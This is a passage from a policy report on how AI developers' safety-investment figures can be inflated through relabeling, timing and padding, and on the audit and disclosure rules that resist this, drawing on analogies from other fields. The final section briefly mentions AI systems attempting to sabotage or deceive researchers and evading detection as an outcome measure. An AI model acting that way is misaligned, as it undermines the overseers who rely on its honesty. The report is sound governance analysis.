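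The worst harm came from neglecting work that no target covered. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift of effort from unmeasured to measured work.

Patient surveys give a rough idea of how much of the improvement was real. In 2004–05, official figures showed 96 percent of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients reported doing so. Patients may misremember how long they waited, so the gap is not a measure of cheating. The survey figure had risen from 69 percent two years earlier, which suggests that waits did get shorter, though by less than the official figures implied.

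Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the data. In the studies they cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organisations had gamed their figures. These are shares of organisations, so they do not show how much of the improvement was false. The lack of audits may have been convenient, since ministers wanted good results as much as hospital managers did.

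Later opinion of the targets has been more favorable. In an account of Bevan's influence, his university, LSE, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as saying that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily" and that the approach undoubtedly worked. That is his opinion rather than the finding of an audit, and LSE had a reason to choose a flattering quotation. But the known cases of altered records do seem too few to explain the gap between England and the rest of the UK.

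Waits got shorter, but the star ratings were not a good guide to the quality of care. One study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of its adult critical care.

### Share buybacks that boards approved

In a share buyback, a company returns cash to shareholders by buying its own shares. The share price typically rises when the company announces the plan. However, the board's approval permits the purchases but doesn't require them. It usually sets a number of shares and no dates, and managers can buy a small fraction of them or none.

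Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied 412 large and medium-sized US companies. These companies adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. At the time, investors were pressing managers to show that they were serving shareholders, and adopting a buyback plan was one way to do so.

The researchers followed each plan for five years and found that companies bought an average of 9 percent of the available shares each year. A company that bought 9 percent of the remaining shares every year would complete about 38 percent of its plan in five years. The companies had similar records on earlier plans, leaving an average of 57 percent of the authorised shares unbought.

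In a starker example, many companies adopted long-term incentive plans that were supposed to tie executives' pay to shareholders' interests. Westphal and Zajac found in earlier work that companies never granted any shares under 54 percent of these plans. The stock market reacted favorably to the unused plans as well as to the ones that companies carried out.

Companies bought fewer of the authorised shares when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac estimated this power partly from whether the chief executive also chaired the board and had arrived before most of its members. A typical difference in power changed yearly purchases by only about 0.4 percentage points, compared with the average of 9.

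Connections between boards mattered more. Companies that shared directors with firms that had bought none of their authorised shares bought about 2 percentage points less a year than companies whose connections had bought all of theirs. Managers may have learned from their contacts that they could announce a purchase without completing it, although companies with similar habits may also choose similar directors.

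An unfinished buyback does not show that the company meant to deceive anyone. SMU's *Why Do Some Firms Announce Stock Buybacks But Not Follow Through?* (2015) describes a theory in which an announcement can draw attention to an undervalued company that investors have overlooked, while a popular company has to buy shares to show that it is undervalued. If the attention raises the price, the shares are less of a bargain, and cancelling the buyback may be sensible.

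Financial trouble may also explain why some companies don't complete the buybacks they announce. The University of Illinois News Bureau describes a study of more than 7,600 programmes from 1980 to 2000, in which companies that showed signs of financial distress were less likely to follow through. Some may have wanted a quick rise in their share price, while others may have run out of money. The motive matters because, as Baker, Veit and Powell point out in *Stock Repurchases And False Signals*, it is illegal for a company to deliberately announce a bigger buyback than it expects to make.

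Completion rates also vary too much between studies to give a standard rate at which companies keep their buyback promises. *The Effect of Mandatory Disclosure on Open-Market Stock Repurchases* (Simkovic, 2009) tracked 365 programmes announced in 2004, just after US regulators began to require quarterly reports on purchases. After 20 months they were 80.3 percent complete on average, compared with 62.6 percent in studies of earlier programmes. Part of the increase may come from better data, because the earlier researchers had to estimate purchases that Simkovic could look up. Even the lower figure is well above what Westphal and Zajac's yearly average implies.

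### What carries over to AI developers

Similar versions of each of these distortions could plausibly occur at a frontier developer. For example, it could relabel product researchers, move staff just before an annual count, or neglect launch reviews to publish papers. OpenAI's compute promise also resembles a buyback plan because it included a quantity but no yearly schedule.

The amounts of distortion measured in other fields do not apply to AI developers' safety figures. Chen and colleagues could detect bunching at a threshold because they had data on thousands of firms, whereas there are only about five frontier developers. If a law required 10 percent of researchers to work on safety and three developers reported between 10 and 11 percent, that might be bunching or coincidence. No such threshold exists at present, so developers have nothing to bunch at.

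Developers also have no standard definition of safety work. Chinese firms had to follow national accounting rules and faced a special audit when they applied for the tax cut, yet relabeling still made up about a quarter of what they reported. Looser definitions should make relabeling easier at AI developers. But a good reputation for safety is a vaguer and weaker reward than a tax cut of 10 percentage points, which gives developers less reason to relabel. It is therefore unclear whether the distortion would be larger or smaller than at the Chinese firms. Applying the 24.2 percent to the example developer would imply that 29 of its 120 safety researchers are relabeled staff, but no evidence supports that number.

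The biggest obstacle is the lack of a second record to compare with the published figure.

| Field | Record that exposed the gap | Equivalent at an AI developer | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese R&D | Other administrative expenses in tax returns | Budgets and headcounts of the teams next to safety | No |
| Banks | Repo volumes between reporting dates | Monthly safety headcounts and compute use | No |
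| English health service | Patient surveys and individual response times | Regular surveys of safety staff and records of their hours | No, apart from occasional accounts by staff |
| Share buybacks | Shares bought each year | Grants paid and compute used each year | Partly, for some grants |

Accounts by staff, such as those about the Superalignment team's compute, can point to a gap without showing exactly how big it is.

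## What happens when the law or investors rely on the figures?

A company that sells shares to the US public has to describe its business in a prospectus, and investors can sue if the description misleads them. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. A safety investment figure in that document would carry more legal risk than the same figure in a blog post.

### What Anthropic told investors

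Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) mentions safety on its first page. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of the board, while the founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements affect who decides how much to spend on safety but don't set an amount.

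An amount would be hard to work out from the company's accounts. Gan (2026), in the economic study *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic plans and assesses this pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Its compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. At most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on paying customers, and the rest covered research, model development, internal use and free users.

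None of these figures isolates safety spending, and the prospectus does not appear to state it separately. Gan took the customers' share from the filing but had to take safety's share from an earlier company post. US accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development costs but not to divide them by purpose, so the omission is not suspicious in itself.

The earlier post, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of the company's AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). It is rare for a frontier developer to measure such a share rather than promise one.

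The figure is also rough, because it covers a single week and, as Gan notes, relies on best-effort labels. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not directly represent the company's overall effort. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems, partly to let them monitor figures like this one.

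Combining the two documents gives a rough estimate of Anthropic's safety spending. If research used 73 percent of the company's compute, safety would get about 4.4 percent of the total, or roughly $240 million in the second quarter. This estimate leaves out salaries, counts compute for free users as research and assumes that one week in July was typical of the three months before it. Quoting "$240 million" to investors without these caveats would suggest more precision than the data can support.

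Investors may not want a high figure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic plays down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company. This is one reader's interpretation, but the incentive is plausible. A large safety budget may impress a job candidate but look like an expense to a shareholder. A developer could therefore gain from defining safety broadly when it recruits and narrowly when it sells shares.

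Some costs of safety would not count under either definition. Anthropic says in the filing that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep pace. A month's delay could cost a company more in lost revenue than it spends on its safety team's salaries, but no safety budget would include that loss.

### When is a misleading claim illegal?

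US securities law treats a prospectus more strictly than other statements. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated an important fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. For a blog post or an interview, investors would usually have to sue under a broader anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, and show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

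Under either rule, the fact has to be material, roughly meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Suppose the example developer states in its prospectus that 200 researchers do safety work full time, when the true number is 120. The statement is false, but the company could argue that a difference of 80 researchers wouldn't matter to investors. That argument would be weaker if the prospectus presented the safety team as the reason customers choose the company.

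A literally true statement can also break the law. If the developer moved 30 researchers into its safety group for a week and reported the resulting 15 percent, that might be a half-truth unless it also disclosed that they were about to move back. Reporting the broad total of 640 "safety staff" would be fairly safe legally if the developer listed the five groups included.

A developer usually takes less legal risk by saying nothing than by saying something misleading. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that half-truths can violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, but pure silence does not. A cautious lawyer therefore has a reason to delete a safety figure instead of defining it properly. A vague claim such as "We invest heavily in safety" is also probably too general to sue over, although the court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere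 opinion can mislead if it omits important facts about its basis.

Promises are harder to challenge in court than reported figures, because a company can honestly change its plans. Investors who sued for fraud over a compute pledge like OpenAI's would need evidence that, when the company made the pledge, it did not intend to keep it or knew that it would not. US law gives many companies extra protection for forecasts that come with suitable warnings, but not for forecasts made in initial public offerings.

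Customers are protected by a different law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, but it does not have to prove intent. A false claim that a team checks every new model for advice on self-harm would fit this test better than an inflated research budget, because parents might rely on that claim when choosing a chatbot for their children.

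Regulators have already acted against exaggerated claims about AI. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against Presto Automation, a listed company whose product took spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found that Presto had claimed the product eliminated the need for human order-taking, when most orders still required human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC could check Presto's claim against records of orders, but a case about safety spending would first have to establish what counts as safety.

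### Does any current rule require a number?

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the internal governance that puts the framework into practice. The law does not require them to publish their safety budget, safety headcount or the share of compute they use for safety, or to meet a minimum for any of these.

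A false figure could lead to penalties of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, which prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. It would probably cover an invented number of staff testing models for biological weapons risks, but not an inflated count of spam moderators, because it defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

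New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and written to take effect in January 2027, is similar. It relies on published safety plans, reports of serious incidents and penalties for false statements, and does not set a minimum for safety spending either.

The European Union comes closest to regulating safety resources. Companies can sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's measure on "allocation of appropriate resources", signatories' management bodies must ensure that the people responsible for managing the most serious risks have suitable staff, money, information and compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

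An "appropriate" standard is harder to game than a percentage because a developer can't satisfy it by changing a denominator, but it is also hard to enforce. If the example developer says 120 safety researchers are enough for its risks, a regulator who disagrees has to show what those 120 are failing to do. A regulator with inside access might be able to show this, but customers and investors could not.

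The newest American commitments also set no amount of compute for safety research, as Gan points out. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with checks by internal teams, independent auditors and a board committee.

### Two proposals for a minimum

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in the journal *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Safety's measured share of research compute at Anthropic would have to rise more than fivefold to reach a third. The comparison is loose, because a budget also covers salaries and "ethical use" includes more than safety research. A developer could count work on fairness or privacy towards the third, often correctly under the proposal's wording.

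AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes minimums for compute instead. The group forecasts AI development and wants the US government to be able to slow it down. One option would require developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research.

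The two proposals differ more than they seem to. If a developer spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research and 25 percent on safety, safety gets a third of the research compute. Under the AI Futures Project's split, the same 25 percent is five sixths of the research compute. The 70 percent minimum for customers is therefore the main limit on capability research, and the safety minimum reserves much of the remaining compute for safety.

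The project does not expect regulators to be able to separate safety research from capability research, because companies know far more than regulators about their own work and much of that work is both. Its main safeguard is that a company would, by default, have to publish the results and code of everything it ran on its safety compute. If it used that compute for capability research, it would pay the full cost of results that its competitors could use.

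The proposal acknowledges that a company that has to publish its code may keep its newest models and methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to the systems that matter most. The project would therefore allow some exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask outside auditors for further exceptions. It would also start the minimum at about 5 percent, low enough that little harm would follow if companies spent all of it on capability research, and raise it only if the safety work seemed useful.

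Alternatively, the company could keep the research private. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety and estimate how much the results could improve the company's other models. This would protect more secrets, but it would again require the judgements that publication was supposed to avoid.

### What a minimum might achieve in Gan's model

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's scenario to ask who should give up the compute for extra safety research. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. In the reference case, this period lasts 18 months, and a developer gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The regulator must also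 limit the loss of services to customers and avoid delaying any capability by more than a year.

Let x be the share of compute for capability research, s the share for safety research and K the total amount of compute, which doubles every six months. For a research model of a given ability, the two kinds of research progress at these rates:

pace of capability research = constant × √(xK)

pace of safety learning, relative to the reference = ½ + ½√(s/0.05)

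Halving the capability share slows capability research to about 71 percent of its former pace. Because compute keeps growing, this delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months. The first half of the safety formula represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. The second half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth.

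If customers can lose 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the period, their share of compute can fall from 45 to 35.2 percent, which raises safety's share to 14.8 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to about 58 percent, or to 51 percent if the developer does more of the safety research early. The 75 percent is a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan presents these results as consequences of the scenario's assumptions, not as forecasts.

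Taking the extra compute for safety from capability research would give safety researchers more time, but customers would wait longer for better models. In the baseline, it is better to take it from customers if more than 63.5 percent of all compute can serve them once the period ends. Capability research becomes the better source if it starts with more than about 64 percent of the compute. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute goes to uses other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should take the extra compute from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal work, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

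Safety work that also advances capability complicates a minimum requirement for safety investment. Gan models this spillover by counting each unit of safety compute as a fifth of a unit of capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes the same ratio, with 25 percent of compute spent on safety advancing capability as much as 5 percent spent directly on capability research.

Suppose a required minimum raises safety's share from 5 to 14.5 percent. If the compute comes from customers, spillover from safety research speeds up capability research by about 2 percent. If it comes from capability research, that research slows by about 8 percent, rather than the 10 percent expected without the spillover. The safety research still lowers the risk in both cases, but the minimum slows AI development less than its supporters might expect.

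Spillover also makes it harder to choose a minimum in advance. It shortens delays, so customers lose less, and a regulator who knew about it could require more safety research. Gan tested fixed shares across 13 versions of how safety research might work, using the 11.5 percent limit. The chosen shares came within 0.15 percentage points of the best available result without spillover, but could miss it by as much as 5.9 points with spillover.

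The model also assumes that outsiders can see how a developer uses its compute, that they can enforce the shares, and that the developer has no aims of its own. Relabeling is therefore impossible in the model, but its formulas suggest how much damage relabeling could do. Suppose that, under a rule intended to reduce risk, customers give up 9.8 percent of all compute for "safety research" that is really capability research. Capability research, the most dangerous work, would then have 59.8 percent of the compute instead of 50 and would run about 9 percent faster.

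### Meeting a minimum on paper

A minimum for safety staff would be even easier to meet without doing more safety work. Suppose a law required 20 percent of researchers to work on safety. The example developer has 120 safety researchers out of 1,000, and another 100 researchers train its models to behave well. It could meet the minimum by counting those 100 as safety researchers too.

| Response | Safety researchers | All researchers | Reported share | Extra people doing safety work |
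|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 120 | 1,000 | 12% | 0 |
| Hire 100 safety researchers | 220 | 1,100 | 20% | 100 |
| Move 80 capability researchers to safety | 200 | 1,000 | 20% | 80 |
| Reclassify 80 of those who train models to behave well | 200 | 1,000 | 20% | 0 |
| Retitle 400 capability researchers as engineers | 120 | 600 | 20% | 0 |

A regulator who received only the percentage couldn't tell the last four rows apart. The retitling would stand out if the developer also had to report its total number of researchers, since a fall from 1,000 to 600 would need explaining. Reclassification is harder to spot and may be justified, since those jobs are borderline. A threshold would also give developers a reason to report figures just above it, as Chinese firms did to get a tax cut.

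A developer can shrink a compute base by training models on machines that the rule does not cover. If safety uses 5 of its 100 units of compute and it moves 50 units of capability research to an uncounted partner, the reported safety share doubles to 10 percent. Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on the resources for AI research has this weakness, because a company can always try to do the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. Lifland's remedy is the audited compute disclosure that Larsen and Dean also propose, ideally with government backing.

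A developer can also pad its safety compute with experiments it learns little from, such as running the same test on a model 10,000 times when 100 would do. In one sample disclosure by Larsen and Dean, 4 percent of compute goes to research that doesn't advance capabilities, 64 percent goes to capability research and 7 percent is idle. If the developer ran pointless safety tests on the idle chips, it could report 11 percent for non-capability research without reducing its capability research. In their second sample, where the developer really has slowed down, non-capability research is also 11 percent, but capability research has fallen to 19 percent.

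Publication discourages companies from hiding valuable capability research in the safety total, but it does less to discourage padding the total with dull experiments, because publishing those reveals no secrets. Outsiders could at least see the padding, and the AI Futures Project would keep the minimum low until the work appeared to be producing results. The project would also let companies meet the minimum by donating compute to non-profits that work on AI safety. This may protect better against padding, because the non-profits would choose the experiments and have a reason to learn from them.

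Larsen and Dean's approach would reduce the reward for padding safety figures by limiting capability research directly. They roughly estimate that capping it at 15 percent of a developer's compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Under such a cap, useless safety tests would help a developer only if they increased its total compute. However, a developer that doubled its compute to serve more customers could double its capability research and stay at 15 percent.

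A cap also gives companies a stronger reason to disguise capability research as other work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition meant to work even if companies reframe their research to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research, and they largely ignore activities that use little compute. Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemption for narrow safety work if auditors could not apply it reliably. Dropping it would close a loophole but also put genuine safety research under the cap.

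Larsen and Dean would have companies log every workload so that the totals can be checked, with details such as the chip-hours, the type of chip, the user, the model and the data. They concede that their basic method would not withstand the pressure companies would face during an enforced slowdown, but argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the error would be larger than the 4 percent share for non-capability research in their first sample. Such an audit could confirm a large shift away from capability research but might miss a safety programme disappearing.

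Anthropic could not yet pass even the basic version, judging by its pooled accounts and best-effort labels. A pilot would show how much work proper records require. The AI Futures Project recommends a pilot with a safety minimum of roughly 5 to 20 percent.

Tsoy models a minimum on how safe a product must be, rather than on how much its developer spends. In that analysis, the requirement leads companies to invest more in safety, but a strict one cuts their profits and might drive the AI model's supplier out of the market. Padding a budget would not help a company comply, but a regulator would need a reliable way to measure safety. It could count common errors, such as bad advice. For a catastrophe that has never happened, it would have to rely on forecasts of risk, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to lobby the people who make those forecasts.

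## Which measures are harder to game?

Regulators, large customers and developers can choose reporting rules that make safety figures harder to inflate. Each rule prevents a particular distortion, but it also has drawbacks and gives developers a new way to look good.

### Rules for counting people

Fixed definitions and a separate line for each kind of work make relabeling visible. If moderation, security and safety research each have their own line, growth in one can't hide a cut in another. Statisticians already separate categories of research staff in this way. OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), an international guide to measuring research and development (R&D), defines researchers, technicians and support staff separately. It also distinguishes an organisation's own employees from outside contributors, and headcount from full-time equivalents.

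Someone would still have to define safety research, and people who disagree about what counts would have to accept that definition. Developers could then rewrite job descriptions to fit it. If the definition covers projects whose main purpose is to reduce harm, a manager can quickly change a project's stated purpose without changing the project.

A stated denominator stops a company from quoting 3 percent of its staff one year and 12 percent of its researchers the next. Publishing the underlying headcounts is safest because readers can then calculate whichever share they want, though competitors will also learn how many researchers the company has.

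The share of compute that a developer spends on safety depends partly on how its total compute is counted. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI considers it debatable whether that capacity belongs in the developer's total. Anthropic books all of the revenue and pays for the compute. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20 percent of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Suppose two developers each use 5 units for safety and 75 for everything else, while cloud partners run another 20 units for each of them. A developer that counts the partners' capacity reports a safety share of 5 percent, while one that excludes it reports 6.25 percent. A rule that excludes partners' capacity would also let a developer raise its reported share by moving non-safety work to them.

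Averages over a period reduce the effect of short-lived transfers, as daily averages do for banks. If the example developer moves 30 people into its safety group for one month-end, a single count rises from 120 to 150, but the average of twelve monthly counts rises only to 122.5. The company has to keep consistent monthly records, which takes a modest amount of work.

However, an average can hide a decline. In the hiring example, the safety team shrank from 120 to 110 over the year, but its twelve-month average was 137 because it peaked in June. If the previous year's average was 120, the developer could report that the team grew by 14 percent.

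Publishing net staff changes deals with this problem. If a company reports 40 hires, 50 departures and a net loss of 10, the 60 advertised openings also become irrelevant. In a very small team, though, the figures could reveal who left. A company could also keep the net change at zero by replacing five experienced researchers with five new graduates, so the figures should include some measure of seniority.

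When a company changes a category, it should recalculate its past figures and keep the old series available. If the example developer starts counting the 100 people who train models to behave well, its total jumps from 120 to 220. Restating the previous year's figure as 220 removes the false growth. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, kept the old series available when it switched a table on R&D staff from headcount to full-time equivalents in January 2010. The headcount version remained in another table, according to a note reproduced by AllThatStats.

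A company can restate past figures under a new definition only if its old records are detailed enough to sort people into the new categories. Restating also lets the company compare both series and pick the definition that shows the better trend. Publishing both series for several years would reduce the benefit of doing this.

### Rules for money and compute

If developers reported resources used rather than promised, the example developer's headline figure would fall from $100 million to $9 million, the amount of its cash that researchers had spent after two years. Spending figures are available later than pledges, and they make a careful five-year grant programme look small at first. Reporting them may also encourage recipients to spend money quickly before the reporting date.

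Compute figures are harder to game when they come from a workload log like the one Larsen and Dean propose, with a label for each job's purpose, and an auditor checks a random sample of the labels against the code and results. A developer that labels a product's training run as safety research then risks being caught.

Auditors have to sample jobs in proportion to the compute they used, rather than giving each job an equal chance. Suppose a developer labels 1,000 jobs as safety research, but one of them is a product training run that uses 40 percent of the chip-hours. An auditor who checks 60 jobs at random has only a 6 percent chance of picking that run. If the auditor instead draws 60 chip-hours at random and looks up the job behind each, about 24 of them will belong to that run.

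Sampling can also estimate the size of the error. If 30 of 100 chip-hours drawn at random from the reported total turn out not to be safety research, the true share of such hours in the total is probably between about 21 and 39 percent. A regulator could reduce the total accordingly without proving that anyone lied.

Logging takes engineers' time, and auditors would see confidential research. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems for some of the checking, because a company can shut down an AI auditor and wipe its memory afterwards. Cloud providers could help confirm the totals. Gan cites work showing that these providers can distinguish training a model from running one, but says safety research is harder to tell from capability research. Developers might therefore attach a small safety test to a large training run and label the whole job as safety.

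### Asking staff how they spend their time

Confidential staff surveys can show whether people are doing safety work when their job titles don't. An outside organisation could ask randomly chosen researchers what they did the previous day and publish only the totals. These would show whether safety researchers who had moved to product teams were still doing safety work.

Surveys interrupt people, and response rates fall if surveys come too often. Staff may also exaggerate how much of their work is safety, because many own shares in the company and most would like to think that their work makes AI safer. It is harder to exaggerate when asked about specific tasks on a specific day than when asked "What share of your work is safety?"

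### What Chan and colleagues would measure

Several of these rules resemble measures proposed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). The paper sets out 14 metrics for tracking how far AI systems are taking over AI research, and how this affects progress and human oversight. Three of the metrics cover the resources behind safety investment figures.

| Metric | Definition | Main limits | Sensitivity |
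|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount | Number and seniority of AI researchers, by team, and the spread of their performance; excludes business staff and people who build products on existing models | Performance is hard to measure; funding, the labour market and changes of strategy also affect numbers | Moderate to high |
| Compute distribution | Compute used for each kind of R&D work, such as training, evaluation, experiments and internal use of models, and for outside customers | More efficient methods need less compute for the same work; companies may sort activities differently | High |
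| Capital share | Compute costs for R&D as a percentage of all R&D spending | A rise may reflect automation, larger training runs, higher chip prices or waste | Moderate |

If a developer spends $3 billion on research compute and $1 billion on researchers and other research costs, its capital share is 75 percent. If the price of compute halves and the developer buys the same amount, the share drops to 60 percent even though the research has not changed.

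These metrics would need adapting to show safety investment. The headcount is split by team, but the compute breakdown has no line for safety research, so a safety experiment would be counted under "experimentation" or "evaluation". With that line added, readers could compare safety's share of researchers with its share of compute. If safety researchers made up 12 percent of all researchers and used 6 percent of the research compute, they would average half as much compute per person as researchers overall.

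Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, but that combining metrics can compensate for the weaknesses of each. For example, companies might use AI for more of their high-stakes decisions while the AI's research output develops more defects, which would be more worrying than either change alone. A fall in safety headcount might mean that AI agents have taken over some of the work, but if the safety team's compute and its members' reported productivity had not risen, a cut in safety work would be a more likely explanation.

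Adding metrics does not help if the same trick works on all of them. Manheim gives the example of testing students in more subjects when they can cheat on every test. A loose definition of safety is such a trick, because it inflates reported headcount, spending and compute at once.

Chan and colleagues also suggest two ways of measuring how people work. One is a regular survey that asks researchers how much AI tools speed up various tasks, which could show whether safety teams are gaining as much as the teams that train new models. The other is software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen and reports average time per activity. Self-reports are subjective. The software would miss time a researcher spends thinking about a problem on the way home, and many employees would worry about what it means for their privacy.

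### Who should see the figures?

Competitors can learn from detailed compute figures how large a company's resources are and how productively it uses them. In 2024, many frontier developers stopped disclosing even the compute for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting. Their candidates for such reporting include compute distribution and capital share, and governments could publish industry-wide aggregates instead of each company's figures.

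Publishing only an industry-wide figure keeps each developer's numbers confidential, but it can also hide the worst performer. Suppose one developer has 1,000 units of compute and uses 2 percent for safety, while four smaller ones have 250 units each and use 10 percent. The industry's share is 6 percent, which doesn't match any developer's share. A government with the individual figures would know about the gap, but a customer or job applicant who saw only the aggregate would not.

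Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues that private disclosure can't build trust by itself. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, also generally prefer public disclosure. They want companies to publish how their research staff and actual use of compute are changing, because they think the public interest usually outweighs commercial sensitivity. But they would keep this disclosure voluntary and legally require only information about how companies manage risks. For safety investment, a sensible compromise would be to publish the totals and shares and show the project logs only to auditors.

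METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has shown that outsiders can check a developer's public account against private data. Over 11 weeks in 2026, its team examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the team reviewed staffing data, training compute and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

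In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but "about 2, and possibly more" would have been much more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

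That case concerned the pace of research, not safety investment, but a safety headcount could go through the same process. The terms of access would matter. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Readers could know how much they were taking on trust only because METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

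### The example developer's statement, rewritten

At the end of the year its safety team shrank, the example developer could have announced 60 new safety positions, 260 people who "contribute to safety" and a $100 million pledge. The table instead shows a statement that follows the rules, assuming that the developer hired 80 moderators and that its total compute rose from 40 to 100 units.

| Line | Previous year | This year |
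|---|---|---|
| Full-time safety researchers at year-end | 120 | 110 |
| Full-time safety researchers, twelve-month average | 120 | 137 |
| Safety researchers hired and departed | 15 and 15 | 40 and 50 |
| Safety research by part-time staff, contractors and fellows | 45 full-time equivalents | 45 full-time equivalents |
| Trust and safety staff | 200 | 280 |
| Security staff | 180 | 180 |
| People who train models to behave well | 100 | 100 |
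| Policy staff | 40 | 40 |
| All researchers at year-end | 1,000 | 1,375 |
| All staff at year-end | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| Compute used for safety research | 3 units | 5 units |
| Compute used for all research | 20 units | 50 units |
| Compute used for everything | 40 units | 100 units |
| Own cash paid to outside safety researchers | $6 million | $9 million |
| Own cash those researchers used | $3 million | $6 million |

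Readers can now work out that full-time safety researchers fell from 12 to 8 percent of all researchers, and that safety's share of research compute fell from 15 to 10 percent. The 60 openings and the $100 million no longer appear. Neither does the figure of 260 people, because the 150 who worked part-time or for part of the year now count as 45. The developer could still add up its five groups and announce that "safety staff" had grown from 640 to 710, but the table would show that moderators accounted for all of the growth.

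The developer can still make itself look good by truthfully saying that it used two thirds more compute for safety research than in the previous year, or that its average safety team was 14 percent larger. A press release with only these two claims would suggest that the company was increasing its commitment to safety, when safety was growing more slowly than the rest of the company.

The table also doesn't show whether the 40 new researchers were as good as the 50 who left, whether the 5 units of compute ran useful experiments, or whether the developer would have done the same work anyway for commercial reasons. An audit could detect blatant padding, but someone would also have to judge the research to answer these questions.

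### Measuring safety instead of resources

Outcome measures, which track whether systems are becoming safer, are closer to what people care about than resource measures, and they don't penalise a developer that achieves more with fewer resources. But developers can game outcome measures too, sometimes more easily.

One obvious outcome to count is how often a company's AI systems try to sabotage or deceive its researchers. Chan and colleagues include this in their list, but warn that systems may evade detection and that it is hard to say which actions count as attempts. A company would also report fewer incidents if it stopped looking for them.

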